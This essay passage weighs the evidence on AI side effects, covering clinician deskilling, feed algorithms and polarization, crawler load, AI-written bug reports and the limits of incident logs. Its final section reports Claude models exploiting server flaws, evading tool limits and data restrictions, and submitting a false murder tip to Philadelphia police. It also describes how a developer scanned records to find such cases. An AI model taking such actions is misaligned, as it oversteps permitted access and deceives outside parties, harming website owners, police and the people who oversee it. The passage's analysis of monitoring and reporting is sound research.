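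But the patients had also changed. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program, so the centers could take more people from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many examinations as before. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The largest falls came at the two centers with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Its search found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills this way.

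It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

Whether the software itself helped depends on the baseline. In the months after its introduction, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. Before AI, the same doctors had found them in 28.4%, so 25.3% is also an apparent loss of 3.1 points, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would have lowered both later figures, and the software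 could have helped without doctors losing any skill.

The Norwegian study found no lasting change. Between the first and last phases, six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is what random drift would look like. The experienced group started with a detection rate of 28.3%, and the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%. That excludes a lasting decline proportionally as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one. The less experienced group's results are harder to interpret because its final phase came 17 months after the first on average, and the extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

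The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, could both be right because they tested the doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. The Polish test is more relevant to a hospital that intends to keep its software, because its doctors will need their own skills when the software fails or misses something.

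Learning with AI may also help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with the software got better results in later colonoscopies. But they studied only six endoscopists, so one or two unusually good trainees could have made the difference.

Customer support provides better evidence of a benefit. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes a system that learned from successful conversations and suggested replies to workers during customer chats. When the system broke down, workers who had been using it still outperformed workers who had never had it. The gains were largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. The outages show what workers remembered soon after losing the system, but not how much they would remember a year later.

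The workers saw other benefits too. Customers became more polite to them, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. The system's designers had built it to favor empathetic replies, so they had steered some of these effects.

The results may differ because some tools let people practice a skill while others do the work for them. Support workers had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer, and they saw the same problems repeatedly. Students using GPT Base could simply copy the answer. If so, whether a tool builds or erodes skill depends on how people use it, and a developer who measures only completed work could easily choose the version that leaves users less skilled.

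### Public debate

Social media companies use machine learning to predict which posts a user will like, share or reply to, and show those posts first. The target is engagement, which doesn't measure whether posts make people hate their opponents.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what Twitter's ranking algorithm promotes. In early 2023 they asked 806 users about posts the algorithm had selected for them and posts they would have seen in time order. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in time order, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the selected political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer these posts to the political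 posts in time order.

This side effect has a clear baseline, and the algorithm could have reduced hostility instead. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility but also showed users less from the other side, which could isolate them further from opposing views.

Changing what people see doesn't necessarily change what they think. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from samples of more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarization didn't change significantly.

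A related experiment reduced what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party. The experiment had more than 23,000 participants, enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

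Two later experiments did change people's attitudes. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

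In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. Those who switched the other way didn't move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

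This could help explain why the Meta experiments found so little. They turned the ranking off for people who had used it for years, so any effect that worked through the accounts people follow would have remained. Such experiments can show that switching off an algorithm doesn't undo its effects, but they can't show that it never had any.

Switching to time order also changes many things at once. In the study by Guess and colleagues, it showed Facebook users less uncivil material but more political material and more from untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have offset one another. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how prominently one kind of post appeared. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* that Meta temporarily changed its ranking around the election to show less news from untrustworthy sources, so users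 who kept the ranked feed may have seen less of it than they normally would.

The numerical results also conflict less than the headlines do. If people's feelings about the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a two-point change is 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out. An effect of this size hardly matters for one person but could matter in an electorate, particularly if it builds up over years. None of these experiments lasted long enough to tell whether it does.

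The experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else's stayed the same. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because the ranking favors such posts, people whose feeds are in chronological order will read those posts too. Comparing the two groups would then miss that part of the harm. It would also miss part of the benefit if the ranking favored better posts.

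Of the effects in these studies, the promotion of hostility comes closest to a harm that most people would recognize, since the users didn't want it. A shift towards conservative views shows that an engagement target can push opinion in one direction, but not that the direction is against human interests, because some people would welcome the shift and others would object to it.

### Shared services

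AI developers collect text with crawlers, programs that download one web page after another. In March 2025 Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, published *Please Stop Externalizing Your Costs Directly into My Face*, a complaint about spending 20% to 100% of the working time in any given week defending the site from aggressive crawlers. According to Willis and colleagues, crawlers competing for training data accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline by flooding them with requests.

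Operators of overloaded sites have more reason to complain about crawlers than those with capacity to spare, so complaints can't show how common the problem is. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, measured all its traffic. *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects* (2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. These programs generated about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps on servers near them, but crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from a central data center.

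Some sites have quickly reduced the load from AI crawlers. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported in *AI Crawlers Need to Be More Respectful* (2024) that blocking the crawlers had cut its daily traffic from 800 gigabytes to 200. The server was soon back to normal, but its operators can't recover the time they spent defending it, and a site that blocks crawlers may also keep out some readers.

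Reviewers' time is hard to protect because someone has to read a submission to judge whether it is worth reading. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI-written text and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour.

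At those rates, the team spends at least 30 hours reading 20 reports for each real vulnerability it finds. About four of the 20 are AI-written junk and take at least six of those hours. Most of the useless reports did not obviously come from a machine, so AI was adding to an existing problem. Curl stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026, which removed one reason to send bad ones.

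Curl also benefited from AI. In *A New Breed of Analyzers* (2025), Stenberg described a long list of possible flaws that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI tools. Curl's developers fixed about 50 bugs as a result. Rogers was looking for flaws, so the fixes were intended, and the side effect was the time developers spent on his list. This time the work was worth it, partly because a knowledgeable person had chosen the tools and checked their output.

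Some discoveries were closer to accidents. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Finding flaws was still the systems' job, but these extra discoveries benefited people who use the programs.

Chatbots may draw contributors away from question-and-answer sites even when nobody submits bad content to them. When a programmer asks a chatbot for help instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the answer stays private and others cannot find it later. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums,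 where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the comparison sites.

The researchers found that the decline in questions wasn't limited to duplicates or low-quality posts, and that both beginners and experienced users posted less. If only repetitive questions had disappeared, volunteers would have saved time and the public archive would be just as useful. The figures therefore show a loss to the archive. They don't establish a net loss to programmers, who also gained quick answers that these counts don't include.

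The same chatbot seems to affect similar shared resources differently. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, also found a decline at Stack Overflow but no similar decline in Reddit communities that discuss programming. They suggest that social ties protect a community, because people who visit for company as well as answers have a reason to stay.

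A loss of this kind could lead to further losses. People answer questions partly because others ask interesting ones, and people visit because someone is likely to answer. Chatbots are also trained on public answers, so fewer new answers may leave them with less training data about new programming tools. Six months of data can't show whether either effect will happen.

### Incident reports

On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal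 real-world effects.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

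The police system marked the fake murder tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The harm was small partly because the filter stopped the tip. A detective who received it could have wasted days on it or suspected an innocent person.

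The test resembles a sample that could be used to estimate how often side effects are harmful, because nobody had picked the pages for that purpose. But that would require a record of everything the model did on those pages, including anything helpful. If the model had used a contact form on another page to report a broken link, and the site's owner had fixed it, neither the owner nor Anthropic would have had any reason to file a report.

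Public databases have the same gap. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI events. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) explains why the event counts as an "incident or hazard". An accidental benefit is neither, so the monitor would not include it.

More reports wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose AI agents cause 4,000 harmful side effects and 6,000 helpful ones in a year. People report 1% of the harmful ones and none of the helpful ones, so the log contains 40 harms. If the agents instead caused 8,000 harmful side effects and 2,000 helpful ones, and people reported only 0.5% of the harmful ones, the log would still contain 40 harms. The logs are identical, even though most side effects are helpful in the first case and harmful in the second. If we knew the reporting rate, we could estimate the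 number of harms, but not the number of benefits.

Developers can count harms more accurately by searching for them systematically. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had found three of them by scanning about 141,000 records of its models' work. The fourth was in relevant records that this search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

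Four serious incidents in 9.2 million flagged records is about one in 2.3 million. This is more useful than the count alone, but it isn't a rate for AI agents in general, because most of those records were not security tests and the models in the four incidents were running without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's released models from such misuse. The search also looked for serious harm, so it would not have found a model that had accidentally helped an outside organization.

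A single incident can do both harm and good. When a model breaks into a server through a basic flaw, the owner may learn of the flaw and repair it before a criminal finds it. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved in the cases it published in October. If those agencies then fixed their systems, the intrusions may have left some of them safer, but a log would record only the intrusions.

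Logs are also poor evidence of whether harm is growing. If reported incidents double in a year while the number of agents triples, reports per agent fall by a third, even though total harm may have risen. Better monitoring can raise the count when nothing else has changed. Publicity may also raise it, since website owners who read about the Philadelphia tip may start checking their own forms for messages from AI systems.

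One good report can still be enough to show how a particular harm happens. The Philadelphia case exposed a gap in a list of forbidden actions, and a developer can close that gap without knowing whether side effects are harmful on average. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. That should prevent similar accidents on outside websites during its tests, as well as any helpful side effects.
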